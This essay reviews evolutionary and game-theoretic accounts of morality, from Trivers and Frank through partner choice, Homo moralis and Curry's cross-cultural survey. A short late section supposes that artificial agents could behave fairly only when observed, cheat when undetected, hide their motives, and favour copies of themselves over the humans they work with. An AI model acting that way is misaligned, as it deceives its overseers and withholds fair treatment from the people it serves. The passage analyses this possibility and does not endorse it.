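Trivers argued, in a passage that Baumard and colleagues quote, that people should distrust anyone who makes amends out of calculation, because the same calculation may lead that person to cheat later, when nobody would find out or the victim is unlikely to survive. Calculated amends are therefore worth less than amends made out of guilt, but only to partners who can tell the two apart.

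### The advantage of being known to blush

The economist Robert Frank built a theory on that ability in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes helps when a task requires trust.

A shop owner wants to open a branch in a distant town, where she cannot check the till. A purely calculating manager would steal whenever it was safe. He can promise not to, and may even mean it, since he wants the job, but once the owner has gone home he has no reason to keep his word. The owner can foresee this, so she doesn't hire him, and he loses a salary he would have been glad to earn honestly. She hires someone who would feel terrible about stealing. The new manager's conscience keeps him from taking money from the till, but it also gets him the salary.

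Frank argues that many profitable ventures require people to commit themselves to acts that will look unattractive when the time comes. A taste for honesty can make them keep that commitment. This works only if other people can detect the taste and if those who lack it find it hard to fake. If a purely self-interested person could blush at will, they would be hired for a position of trust and then steal from their employer.

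The donation game shows how reliable the signal has to be. Suppose some people are blushers, who always give, and the rest are calculators, who never do. People meet once, and blushers try to find each other. Everyone gains 3 when their partner is a blusher, but blushers also lose 1 in every meeting by giving. Blushers therefore do better only if their chance of meeting a blusher is more than 33⅓ percentage points higher than a calculator's. In a population split evenly between the two types, if blushers meet blushers 70% of the time and calculators meet them 30% of the time, blushers average 1.1 and calculators 0.9. If the figures are 60% and 40%, blushers average 0.8 and calculators 1.2, so conscience dies out.

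Checking a partner also takes effort, so calculators can survive even when checking is perfectly accurate. Suppose a check lowers a blusher's payoff by 0.3. A blusher who checks and finds another blusher gets 1.7, while one who trusts a random stranger gets 3*p* − 1 on average, where *p* is the share of blushers. Once blushers make up more than 90% of the population, they do better by not checking, so they stop, and calculators prosper until checking is worthwhile again. The population settles at about nine blushers to one calculator, so the existence of some people without much conscience isn't evidence against the theory.

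People seem to have some of the ability the theory requires. In an experiment that Baumard and his co-authors describe, 122 secondary school students anonymously decided how much to share with someone else, then guessed what their classmates had done. They guessed better than chance, and were more accurate about friends and about classmates they disliked than about others. The more generous students also tended to be friends with one another. However, "better than chance" is a weaker standard than the one-third margin in the example. The students had also known each other for some time, so the theory is more convincing for people who live in the same village than for strangers.

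### When nobody can see what anyone wants

The theory fails completely if preferences are hidden and partners meet at random. Blushers and calculators then have the same chance of meeting a blusher, so in the donation game calculators are always ahead by 1, the amount a blusher gives up by giving.

Economists have proved much more general versions of this result using the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines material payoffs, and payoffs determine which preferences spread. Ely and Yilankaya, and separately Ok and Vega-Redondo, showed in 2001 that selfish preferences do best when preferences are hidden and matching is random. In 2007 Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya compared different degrees of visibility. Wang and Wu (2026) summarise the findings in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*: only efficient outcomes can survive when everyone's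 preferences are fully visible, self-interested behaviour is robust when preferences are fully hidden, and these tendencies remain when preferences are almost fully visible or almost fully hidden.

Visible preferences let agents treat different partners differently. If a population has settled into mutual refusal, newcomers who can recognise one another can give among themselves and refuse everyone else. They do at least as well as the old residents in every meeting and better in some. Newcomers cannot do this when preferences are hidden. Güth and Kliemt showed in 1998 that even conditional cooperators, who give only to those who will give back, cannot survive under those conditions because they cannot tell whom they are facing.

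These results are about motives and don't rule out cooperation, since selfish agents who expect to meet again can still give to each other in every round. But if motives are hidden and people cannot choose their partners, selection doesn't favor sincere cooperation over selfish cooperation. A theory in which cooperation produces real moral feeling therefore can't make both assumptions.

### Choosing and being chosen

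Baumard and his co-authors drop the assumption that people cannot choose their partners. They contrast two ways to deal with a cheat. Under partner control, people are stuck with each other, and the victim retaliates, as in Grim Trigger. Under partner choice, the victim leaves and finds somebody better, as some reef fish do. A cleaner fish can eat the parasites on a larger fish, its client, or cheat by eating the client's mucus. A cheated client swims off to another cleaner. The cheat loses a client, even though the client has no interest in punishing it.

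Partner choice also narrows the wide range of divisions of a joint gain that the folk theorem allows. When two people have nobody else to work with, almost any share is better than nothing, so the weaker one has to accept a bad deal. Now suppose many partners are available and everyone has the same opportunities. Two people who do equal work can produce 10 units together, and other such pairs split them evenly. Anyone offered 3 will leave to get 5 with someone else, however hard the first partner bargains.

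The same logic applies to unequal contributions. Suppose one partner works three hours, the other works one, and the venture brings in 8 units. If each hour brings the same return, they get 6 and 2. If the first partner were offered only 5, she could get 6 by taking the one-hour role in three other ventures, for 2 units each. People with rare skills also get more, because any venture they join will be productive.

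This result depends on both sides having equal opportunities outside the deal. In the model of blue-eyed and red-eyed agents, reds accepted a third of the cake from blues because chance decided whom they met. If reds could turn blues down and share equally with other reds, blues would have to offer them half. But if blues controlled something that reds could not get elsewhere, the unequal rule could last.

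There is a reasonable case that early humans could choose whom to cooperate with. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people move between camps so easily that one person in a quarrel often leaves before anyone admits there is a quarrel. Among the Chenchu of India, a person usually had only two or three other groups to join, and a notorious troublemaker might find none that would keep him. Partner choice has also kept traders honest without courts, among medieval European merchants, Jewish jewellers in New York and Chinese middlemen in South Asia. But a trader who fears losing customers may be honest for purely selfish reasons, so these trading examples support the claim that partner choice encourages honest behaviour, but not the claim that it selects for real moral feeling.

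### From calculation to conscience

Baumard and his co-authors ask the reader to choose between two possible partners, Bob and Ann, who have both been reliable so far. Bob respects other people's interests when it suits him, while Ann does so because she thinks she should. Sooner or later Bob will have a chance to cheat safely, and he will take it, so Ann is the better choice. People who can spot the difference will pick partners like Ann, and over many generations there will be more people like her.

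Bob's best defence is to behave exactly like Ann whenever anyone might find out. The authors give several reasons why this is difficult. People judge each other by more than results. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought less of an administrator who hesitated for a long time, even if he chose the boy. When the choice was between two boys' lives, they thought better of an administrator who took his time. Bob would have to fake the hesitation as well as the decision. Humans also gossip, so a single mistake can ruin his reputation with people he has never met.

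Suppose a secret theft would gain Bob 1 unit, and exposure would lose him 100 units in partnerships. He should steal only when the chance of exposure is below 1%. If his estimates are typically off by two or three percentage points, he will spend a lot of effort trying to identify those occasions and fail. Someone who simply hates stealing misses a few safe opportunities but avoids the large losses. Baumard and his co-authors conclude that actually being moral may well be the most efficient way to get a good moral reputation.

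They therefore propose that morality evolved in two steps. First, partner choice meant that sharing fairly benefited people, so they did it out of self-interest. Then competition between partners favoured those who valued fairness for its own sake. This order explains how conscience could have started. A willingness to share is useless to the first individual who has it, since nobody returns the favour. But in a population that already cooperates for selfish reasons and looks for reliable partners, the first sincerely fair person is immediately a more attractive partner.

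On the partner-choice view, selfish motives are often enough for people to give things away, and moral feelings make them reliable when the incentives run out. Trivers, by contrast, thought that people need these feelings to give anything away.

The theory also predicts that partner choice should favour fairness over self-sacrifice, because nobody wants a partner who would sacrifice them for the greater good, even if philosophers admire such a person. Love for one's children and loyalty to friends have a separate explanation, because they lead people to favour particular individuals, whereas fairness sometimes requires giving a stranger his due. The sympathy that Byrnes tries to explain is therefore mostly outside the theory.

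The argument for the second step is good but incomplete. It shows that a dependable partner does better than a clumsy schemer, but a person who followed the rule "never steal" from mere habit would be just as dependable, and would also save the effort of calculating. The hospital experiment suggests why a feeling might do better than a bare rule, since people look for signs that someone cares as well as signs that he complies. But the experiment doesn't show whether they would still reject a partner with a perfect record and merely odd motives.

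### Reputation and the Nash product

*Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer* (André, 2022) models partner choice mathematically. It assumes that selection favours people who look like good investments to potential partners. In every interaction, people can take more now, or take less and look better later. In a simple two-player model, this trade-off leads them at equilibrium to maximise the generalised Nash product.

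The generalised version gives each party's gain over its outside option a weight:

(first party's gain)^*w* × (second party's gain)^(1 − *w*)

With *w* at one half, this gives the same division as the ordinary Nash rule, which gave each party a gain of 40 in the earlier example of 100 units. If *w* is three quarters, the first party gains 60 and the second gains 20. If either gain is zero, the product is also zero, so André infers that everyone in an interaction deserves to get something out of it.

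André proposes that human morality is a device for calculating this solution. A person who gives someone "what they deserve" would be estimating the outcome of bargaining that never took place. From this idea, André derives that people should act in ways that would maximise welfare if everyone acted likewise, that any area of social life can become a moral matter, and that what is right depends on the context. It also follows that duties can seem like matters of principle unrelated to bargaining, even though a bargain explains them.

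Binmore also expected fairness to end up close to the Nash solution, but he derived this from the original position and a slow cultural adjustment of social indices. André's theory requires only that agents' present conduct affects their future partnerships. Both theories share the weakness of the Nash rule, which does not account for how people got their outside options.

### An organ for fairness

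In *The Origins of Fairness*, Baumard calls the moral sense a "mental organ" that is autonomous, universal, innate and domain-specific. This is very close to what this debate calls a module, and Baumard arrives at it by reasoning from cooperation. Evidence for an innate moral faculty would therefore not count against a cooperation-based origin, just as the fact that the eye is a specialised organ does not count against the view that eyes evolved because seeing is useful.

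André describes morality as a "domain-general" calculator. This is compatible with morality being a specialised organ if the organ performs a single kind of calculation and applies it to everything from shared meals to inheritance.

However, partner choice doesn't require an organ of this kind, because it rewards people for being reliable partners, whatever makes them reliable. A general drive for approval, like the one Byrnes proposes, could also keep people honest when they are alone, and so could guilt and anger acquired by ordinary learning, as Prinz suggests. The case for a special faculty still has to rest on evidence about minds, such as the trolley experiments.

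### What if everyone did the same?

Other economists drop the assumption that partners meet at random, and keep preferences hidden. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, study agents who neither choose their partners nor know what their partners want. They allow almost any preferences to compete, including selfish, altruistic and spiteful ones, and find that a single family stands out. An agent of this family, which they call *Homo moralis*, has the following utility:

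utility = (1 − *k*) × own payoff + *k* × own payoff if the other did the same

The number *k*, from 0 to 1, is the agent's degree of morality. At 0 the agent is purely selfish, and at 1 it follows a version of Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only as they could want everybody to act.

In the donation game, giving lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, whatever the partner does. If the partner made the same choice, each would get 2 by giving and 0 by refusing, so giving raises this hypothetical payoff by 2. The agent weights the hypothetical payoff by *k* and its actual payoff by 1 − *k*, so it gives when 2*k* is greater than 1 − *k*, or when *k* is above one third. In general, the threshold is *c*/*b*, the cost of giving divided by the benefit to the partner. An agent above the threshold gives even to a partner who refuses.

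In Alger and Weibull's theorem, the *k* that can resist invasion by rare newcomers with other preferences equals the index of assortativity, which measures how much like meets like. For a rare type, the index is the chance that one of its members meets another.

The donation game shows why. Suppose everybody refuses to give, and a few givers appear who meet each other with probability *σ*. They average 3*σ* − 1, which is more than the residents' 0 if *σ* is above one third. Now suppose everybody gives, and a few refusers appear. They meet givers with probability 1 − *σ* and average 3(1 − *σ*), which is more than the residents' 2 only if *σ* is below one third. An agent whose *k* equals *σ* gives exactly when refusers can't do better than givers. It already behaves as would be best for a newcomer, so a newcomer can't do better by behaving differently.

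The value of *σ* depends on how traits spread and who deals with whom. If each child takes its values from one parent at random, a child with a rare new value shares it with a sibling half the time, so *σ* is one half, and siblings should give to each other. For unrelated people, Alger and Weibull imagine business students in classes of 100. A teacher's new ideas about ethics convince 40 students in one class, and after graduation half of all partnerships are between classmates. *σ* is then about 0.2, and the stable type in our donation game would refuse to give.

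The figure changes if people can see who belongs to which group. When a convinced student deals with a classmate, the chance that the classmate is also convinced is 39 in 99, or about 0.39, while with an outsider it is zero. The stable type then gives to classmates and refuses everyone else. Alger and Weibull expect the same pattern for language, religion, nationality and ethnicity, and expect a person to be quite moral within the family and quite selfish in the market. With zero assortativity, their theorem is consistent with the earlier results that favour the selfish.

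In the theorem, selection acts on behaviour, and only indirectly on motives. In the donation game, an agent with a *k* of 0.3 acts exactly like an egoist, so selection can't favour one over the other. Alger and Weibull also show that simple creatures, each programmed to play one fixed strategy, would evolve the same behaviour as their rational moralists under the same conditions. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect some generosity among agents who mostly meet their own kind, but much less reason to expect that they have a conscience.

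### Moralists against altruists

Alger and Weibull stress that *Homo moralis* differs from an altruist, who adds a share of the other person's payoff to their own. The two behave alike in the donation game, where an altruist who counts the other's payoff at more than one third of their own also gives, but they can behave differently in other games. Suppose two players get nothing if they make the same choice, but if they choose differently, the one who picks A gets 2 and the one who picks B gets 1. In a country where everyone picks A, everyone gets nothing. A selfish visitor picks B, as does an altruist, and their partners get 2. A visitor with a *k* of 1 asks what would be best if both players did as she does, and so tosses a coin. Her partners average 1, so the locals do better with a selfish visitor than with her.

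Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a counterexample to the theorem as published. Two players contribute to a shared project whose value depends mostly on the larger contribution, and a contribution of *x* costs *x*². With an index of one half, the supposedly stable moralist contributes 1.5 and earns 3.75. A newcomer that is indifferent between 1.45 and 1.55 and picks either at random can earn about 3.751, so it can invade. One step in the original proof requires newcomers' preferences to be concave, which allows only one peak, but this newcomer's preferences have two. The theorem holds once it excludes such newcomers, and Akdeniz and colleagues call the failure relatively minor.

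Their more relevant objection is that a moralist who asks "what if we both did this?" overlooks the gain from taking different roles, while an altruist sees it. If the larger effort counts most, for example, two partners do best when one works hard and the other takes it easy. Once players can randomise or agree on different roles, the original moralist can lose to ordinary altruists whose concern for others equals the index. Redefining "doing the same" as following the same rule, coin tosses included, improves the moralist, but every equilibrium among these improved moralists is also an equilibrium among altruists.

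Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, add that the original definition of stability has a loophole. A type counts as stable if it earns more than newcomers in every equilibrium, so in a game with no equilibrium of the permitted kind, it counts as stable without any comparison of payoffs. They conclude that the moralist never wins when it behaves very differently from the altruist.

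The theory's link between assortment and generosity still holds, and biologists already knew it as Hamilton's rule. The rule predicts altruism when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost, which gives the same threshold of *c*/*b*. These models don't support the claim that evolution prefers duty to sympathy, because an agent in them could reach the same conduct by asking Kant's question or by caring about its partner.

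Assortment is also unlikely to explain what is special about human morality. The 2020 paper points out that human populations are not unusual in how often genetic relatives interact, and that people have moral concern for complete strangers. Culture may create other kinds of assortment, but humans are also better than other animals at working out what others want, so a theory that assumes hidden preferences fits them rather badly. This is a reason to reconsider theories in which people can detect one another's preferences.

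### Choosing partners without seeing their motives

Wang and Wu combine the two approaches in a model where agents choose their partners. They first consider the case where agents can see each other's preferences, then the case where they can't. Every matched pair settles on a pattern of play that neither wants to break, and the matching is stable if no two agents would both gain by leaving their partners for each other.

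When agents can see each other's preferences, purely selfish ones can fail because pairs of them may get stuck in wasteful equilibria such as mutual refusal. Agents who care only about the total payoff can also fail, because they don't mind how it is divided and others can leave them with a small share. The agents who succeed have both motives, ranked in a strict order. One successful type insists on the largest possible total and then, among the ways to achieve it, wants as much as possible for itself. If an agent of this type gets a bad share, it can find another of the same type and agree to divide the maximum equally. These agents therefore reach efficient and fair outcomes without caring about fairness itself.

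When preferences are hidden, this type can lose its advantage. An agent who leaves a bad partner to look for a like-minded one might attract an impostor, and that risk may keep it from leaving. A type that Wang and Wu call parochial still succeeds. Its members get satisfaction only from dealing with their own kind, and within the group they want the largest total payoff. A partnership with an outsider is worthless to them, so they risk nothing by leaving it, and they keep moving until they sort themselves into groups of their own.

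This is an exception to the rule that selfish agents do better when motives are hidden, but it supports only a narrow morality. In a related model by Jonathan Newton (2017), where the degree of assortment itself evolves, Kantian preferences can also prevail when they come with a preference for one's own kind. Wang and Wu assume that partners can find each other without friction and make agreements that neither side wants to break, which is a lot to assume about early humans.

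### What the theories require of other agents

All these theories assume that preferences spread when they bring their owners material success. An agent that somebody designed once and never copied falls outside them. Agents qualify if doing well leads to more of them, whether through reproduction, through imitation or because customers pick the successful designs. Each theory then adds a condition of its own:

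| Theory | Condition on the agents | Prediction for agents that are not human |
|---|---|---|
| **Trivers** | They meet repeatedly and can recognise cheats | Something that prompts repayment, retaliation and amends |
| **Frank** | Others can detect a binding motive, and few can fake it | Motives that hold when cheating would pay |
| **Baumard and colleagues** | They can change partners, have similar outside options and sometimes betray their real motives | Fair sharing, and then a sincere concern for it |
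| **André** | Present conduct affects future partnerships | Division by the generalised Nash product |
| **Alger and Weibull** | Like meets like more often than by chance | Generosity in proportion to that tendency |
| **Wang and Wu** | They can leave one partner for another freely | Cooperation within their own kind, if motives are hidden |

Agents very different from humans might satisfy Frank's condition better than humans do. If others could inspect an agent's workings and confirm that it would never steal, it would get the job in the distant town without needing to blush. But the agent might just be following a simple rule, without feeling anything like guilt. Humans can't inspect each other's brains this way, so they rely on signs such as blushes, which accompany feelings.

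The argument about Bob and Ann depends on human weaknesses, because it assumes that Bob misjudges risks, tires of calculating and reveals his motives. An agent that could estimate its chances of exposure accurately and with little effort, and hide whatever it wanted to hide, could remain at the first of the two steps, sharing fairly when its reputation was at stake and cheating when it was not. If its partners became better at detecting this, they would push it towards the second step. The outcome therefore depends on whether agents become better at hiding their own motives or at reading those of others.

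Agents that are copies of one design and deal mostly with each other would have an index of assortativity close to 1. They should be extremely generous to each other and have almost no temptation to cheat. If they can also tell their own kind from outsiders, the same theory predicts no generosity towards anyone else, including the humans they work with. Those humans would have to rely on repeated dealings, the freedom to take their business elsewhere, or the ability to see what the agents want.

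## Whether human morality has the content that cooperation predicts

If people have moral sentiments because those sentiments helped them cooperate, people everywhere should praise conduct that solves the problems cooperators face, condemn conduct that makes those problems worse, and have few moral rules about anything else. Researchers can check these predictions against ethnographic records and experiments on fairness.

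### Seven problems of cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry thinks cooperation involves several problems, each of which produces its own kind of morality. Many other theorists treat it as a single problem, usually some version of the donation game. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) lists seven problems and predicts that people in all cultures will regard the behaviour that solves each one as morally good. The last column shows in how many of 60 societies the paper found evidence of this.

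| Problem | Behaviour that should count as good | Societies |
|---|---|---|
| **Helping relatives, who share one's genes** | Caring for family | 47 |
| **Coordinating with others** | Loyalty to the group, following local custom | 44 |
| **Exchange that cheats can exploit** | Returning favours, taking revenge, making amends | 43 |
| **Contests: showing strength** | Bravery | 32 |
| **Contests: giving way** | Respect for superiors | 35 |
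| **Dividing a disputed resource** | Fair division and compromise | 9 |
| **Deciding who keeps a resource** | Respect for property | 54 |

Bravery and deference count as cooperative because they let rivals settle a dispute without a fight, much as red deer do by comparing roars. Respect for property can also prevent fights. Suppose two people want the same fishing spot, which is worth 4 units to either. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the spot or suffering an injury worth −10, so a fight is worth −3 on average. Now suppose the first to arrive will fight for the spot and the second will leave. The newcomer gets 0, which is better than −3, and the occupant keeps the 4, so neither gains by breaking the rule. The opposite rule, under which occupants give way to newcomers, is also an equilibrium of this game, but people living under it could never keep anything for long.

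Only the problem of helping relatives depends on having genes. Almost any agents that shared a world and wanted the same things would face some form of the other six problems. So if Curry is right about humans, much of human morality deals with problems that are not unique to humans.

### Searching the ethnographic record

Curry's team searched the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies, for a sample of 60 societies from six regions. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, including work by an ethnographer who lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The team extracted 3,460 paragraphs on ethics, norms and related topics. Two of the authors read them all and picked out 1,426 that seemed relevant. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged those independently, and the three resolved their disagreements by discussion.

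The 761 paragraphs contained 962 moral judgements about the seven behaviours, and 961 of these were favourable. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a show of dominance, although seven other paragraphs describe them as valuing respect for property. The seven behaviours appeared about equally often in every region. On average, a society had evidence for between four and five of them, and societies with more written about them had evidence for more. Many of the gaps therefore probably reflect what ethnographers happened to record.

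John Locke wrote that there is scarcely a moral principle that some whole society has not disregarded. These results count against him, but 961 out of 962 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders treated a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The categories are also very broad. Reciprocity includes both taking revenge and forgiving people who apologise, so vengeful and forgiving societies both count as support for the theory. And if people condemn a cooperative act, the theory can attribute this to a conflict with some larger form of cooperation, as it does for thieves who loyally help each other rob a bank.

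Fairness was surprisingly rare in the survey, given how central it is to Binmore's theory and to the theory of partner choice, but the survey counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. The third coder, who also counted sharing in general, found fairness in 148 places where the authors did not. The authors excluded these cases because they often could not tell whether the sharing was with relatives, friends or anyone at all. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how common fairness is. It also left out a great deal of praise for generosity that did not fit any one of the seven problems, though this praise would be evidence for a theory of general human kindness.

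In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by using a computer to search the same archive for words associated with each of the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. Their results agreed with the earlier hand-coding. These findings make it less likely that the original result depended on the choice of 60 societies or on the judgement of three readers.

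Neither survey looked for moral rules unrelated to cooperation, so neither could have found any. Paul Bloom, a psychologist who commented on the first survey, points out that the theory is right only if people also don't moralise behaviour unrelated to cooperation. He mentions sex and the treatment of the dead, about which people everywhere seem to have strong moral views. Curry and his co-authors noticed other moral themes in their material, including laziness, honesty, chastity, hospitality and duties to gods and ancestors, and leave open whether cooperation explains them. A better test would collect moral rules first and sort them afterwards. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* takes this approach with lists of acts that traditional societies expected the gods to punish.

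Bloom adds that rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without any notion of right and wrong, so the demands of cooperation alone cannot explain why people have such a notion. Curry's team answers that the theory is about what morality is for. That is a fair answer, but it limits what the surveys can show, because an innate drive to care for one's children, a norm-learning mechanism and good sense could each lead people to praise devoted parents.

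### Care and purity

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, proposes a different list, with five basic moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari and colleagues, uses a later version with six, which splits fairness into a concern for equal shares and a concern for shares in proportion to what people contribute.

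Haidt also thinks that the purpose of morality is to restrain self-interest and make cooperative societies possible, so he and Curry disagree mainly about the list of basic moral concerns. Curry and his co-authors complain that Haidt's list has no separate place for family, reciprocity, bravery or property, and that nobody derived it from a theory that could predict new items. They also object to two items on the list, saying that care lumps together kinds of help that evolved for different reasons and that purity has no explained connection with cooperation. If either is a basic moral concern in its own right, their theory is incomplete.

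On care, Curry's theory predicts that people condemn harm only when it is uncooperative. On this view, an unprovoked attack is wrong, a deserved punishment is right, and an injury in a fair contest is neither. Bloom, by contrast, thinks that hitting someone is about as basic a moral offence as there is. The exceptions for punishment and fair contests fit Curry's theory well, but they also fit a theory in which people dislike harm and sometimes have reasons that outweigh the dislike.

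Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, two other commentators, describe an experiment in which people said they would be more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, yet judged the two acts equally wrong. If moral judgement simply tracked cooperation with relatives, it should have differed between the two cases, as willingness did. Curry's team replies that moral rules are strategies that people follow without recalculating the benefits each time. That would explain why the judgements did not differ, but not why people have this particular rule.

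### What people offer strangers

Curry and colleagues cite economic games as evidence that equal sharing is common across cultures. One is the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a second player a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the second refuses. If both cared only about money and would never meet again, the second would accept any offer above zero, so the first would offer as little as possible.

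*In Search of Homo Economicus*, published in 2001 by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues, reports the results of this game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. University students usually offer between 40% and 50%. The Machiguenga refused only one offer in 21, though most offers were low. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half. In Au and Gnau societies, accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

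How much people gained from working with others outside their family and how much they bought and sold in markets together explained 68% of the variation in offers between societies. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and wealth did not reliably predict offers. Machiguenga families, for example, do most things by themselves, while the people of Lamalera hunt whales in large crews and have detailed rules for dividing the catch. However, the researchers ranked the societies on both features by their own judgement, and with only 15 societies, they could not establish whether cooperation makes people generous or generosity makes people cooperate.

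These results are hard to explain by a fixed innate sense of the fair share, since a typical Machiguenga offer would insult most students. They fit Binmore's view that people bring habits from their everyday dealings into the laboratory, and also Sripada and Stich's view that people are born ready to absorb whatever norms they find. A cooperation-based theory predicts the link with everyday cooperation, while a theory of norm learning would also need to explain which norms spread in order to predict it.

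Refusing a bad offer in the game may also reflect pride or anger more than concern for fairness. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) cite studies in which the smallest offer a person would accept was only weakly related to how generously that person behaved in other games.

### Imagining the bargain

The surveys and games compare societies. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues apply the same idea to an individual's judgement about a single case. They argue that, ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate until they agreed. That is usually impossible or far too much trouble, so people use shortcuts that reach roughly the same result.

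Suppose you are hungry and know that a colleague keeps granola bars in her desk. You could phone her and ask for one. You could imagine asking and guess her answer, which is called virtual bargaining. Or you could remember that she was happy to share last week. Each method takes less effort than the one before and is more likely to go wrong.

People can also save effort by agreeing on something more general than a single granola bar. Two friends may settle, without discussing it, how much weight each should give to the other's convenience, and then use those weights to compare the consequences of their choices as new situations arise. An office may adopt the rule that nobody opens anyone else's desk. People often choose such a rule by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Weighing consequences and following fixed rules, which many psychologists treat as rival systems in the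 mind, would then both be ways to save the effort of negotiating.

This theory differs from one in which people try to maximise total welfare. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first would not agree to it. The Nash bargaining solution gives each person five tokens, worth $15 in total, and most people would probably find that fairer.

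*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants considered someone who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour could not be reached. A simple rule against painting other people's houses would forbid this whatever the sum, while a calculation of total welfare would allow it if the money outweighed the damage, no matter who kept the money. Participants thought it acceptable if the neighbour received a share large enough that the neighbour would probably have agreed. A model of virtual bargaining predicted their judgements better than models based on rules or welfare.

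The theory also predicts that people will put more effort into a decision when more is at stake. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, found that as the stakes rose in two dilemmas, people relied less on a general rule and more on a method that took more effort. The results for language models were mixed. But people often stick to a rule even when lives are at stake, as in the footbridge dilemma. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) similarly argues that limits on mental effort are not enough to explain which method people use.

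The house-painting experiment is good evidence that people sometimes judge an act by asking what the person affected would have agreed to, but much weaker evidence that all the shortcuts exist for the sake of agreement. Lieder, Cheung and Maier point out in *What is Morality for?* that one could combine other moral theories with the same idea of limited effort. A rule against stealing, for example, could save people the effort of negotiating or the effort of calculating everyone's welfare. Only cases where agreement and welfare conflict can distinguish these explanations, and researchers have tested few such cases so far.

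In *The third axis*, Kuhlmeier and Dunfield object that the theory starts too late, because an agreement is of little use unless the other person is reliable. They would add partner choice, which would connect this theory of judgement with theories of why people have a conscience.

### Agreements that people condemn

If moral judgement copies negotiation, people should think it right for the side with the worse alternative to a deal to give way. The psychologists Arthur Le Pargneux and Fiery Cushman tested this in five experiments with 3,025 people in the United States. In one case, described in The Psychologist, one of two businessmen had to spend a day driving to the other's office to close a deal. George's business would be at risk without the deal, while Brian could easily make a similar one with somebody else. Participants thought it more appropriate for George to drive. In general,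 they thought worse of the weaker party than of the stronger one for refusing an unpleasant task or asking the other to do it.

People sometimes judge a rational bargain immoral. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked participants about two scenarios in which theory identifies such a bargain. Over 80% judged it immoral in one scenario, and "immoral" was the most common answer in the other. Two scenarios cannot establish how often morality and bargaining conflict. But if morality were a way of estimating the Nash solution, as André proposed, a large majority should not find that solution immoral in any scenario.

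Levine and colleagues had already mentioned a case of this kind. A worker with no better option accepts very low pay and terrible conditions, and both sides gain from the deal, but many people still consider it wrong. They suggest that people may be applying rules that suit society as a whole, where anyone might sometimes be on the weaker side. Another possibility, which Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman suggest in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, is that people accept the effects of bargaining power only in situations they already see as bargaining. That would explain the difference between a business trip and a shared dessert. But then something other than bargaining must determine which situations count, and the worker's case is a problem for this explanation because people obviously bargain over wages.

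Human morality therefore seems to include a good deal of bargaining, limited by some impartiality. Other agents that only estimated bargains would treat the weak worse than most people think right. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, recommend a version of the theory for AI systems, but modify it to centre on impartial deliberation.

### Purity and private conduct

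People also condemn acts that seem to affect nobody else, such as consensual sex between adult siblings or eating forbidden foods. Levine and colleagues say that their theory does not explain these judgements, but Curry and his co-authors suggest that sexual morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation about sex. On this view, infidelity breaks an agreement, monogamy shares out partners more equally, and eloping defies the elders who arrange marriages.

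These examples are plausible, but others are strained. The authors suggest that people may consider masturbation shameful in men because it hints that a man cannot attract a partner. That might explain embarrassment or mockery, but it doesn't explain why anyone would call the act a sin. They offer four possible explanations for the Indian taboo against killing cows: people may see the cow as a mother, a symbol of the group, a benefactor who deserves gratitude, or a sign of wealth. A theory that can explain one taboo in this many ways would be very hard to refute.

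Fitouchi, André and Baumard have a more specific theory of rules against drunkenness, gluttony, idleness and lust. Cooperating often means giving up a tempting gain now to benefit from a relationship later, which takes self-control. Many people believe that indulging one's appetites weakens self-control. They therefore think that a neighbour who drinks or sleeps around is more likely to cheat, neglect his family or fail to pay his debts, and they see his private habits as their concern. In the repeated donation game, for example, a player keeps giving only if he cares enough about later rounds. If drinking makes him care less about those rounds, his partners have reason to object to it.

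The theory requires only that people hold the belief about self-control, not that the belief is true. Critics questioned how much such beliefs influence moral judgement, whether "purity" is a clear enough idea to explain, and how closely morality is tied to cooperation. In *The puritanical moral contract*, Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2023) defend the theory against these criticisms.

The self-control explanation works well for alcohol and gluttony, but less well for a rule against pork, since eating pork shows no less self-control than eating lamb, or for rules about how to treat a corpse. Food rules could instead mark group membership, and rules about corpses could have started as protection against disease. Each of these suggestions is reasonable, but separate explanations for each kind of rule support the cooperative view less than a single explanation for all of them would. An experiment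 could test the self-control explanation by telling people that someone's indulgence had no effect on that person's reliability, and measuring whether they still condemned it.

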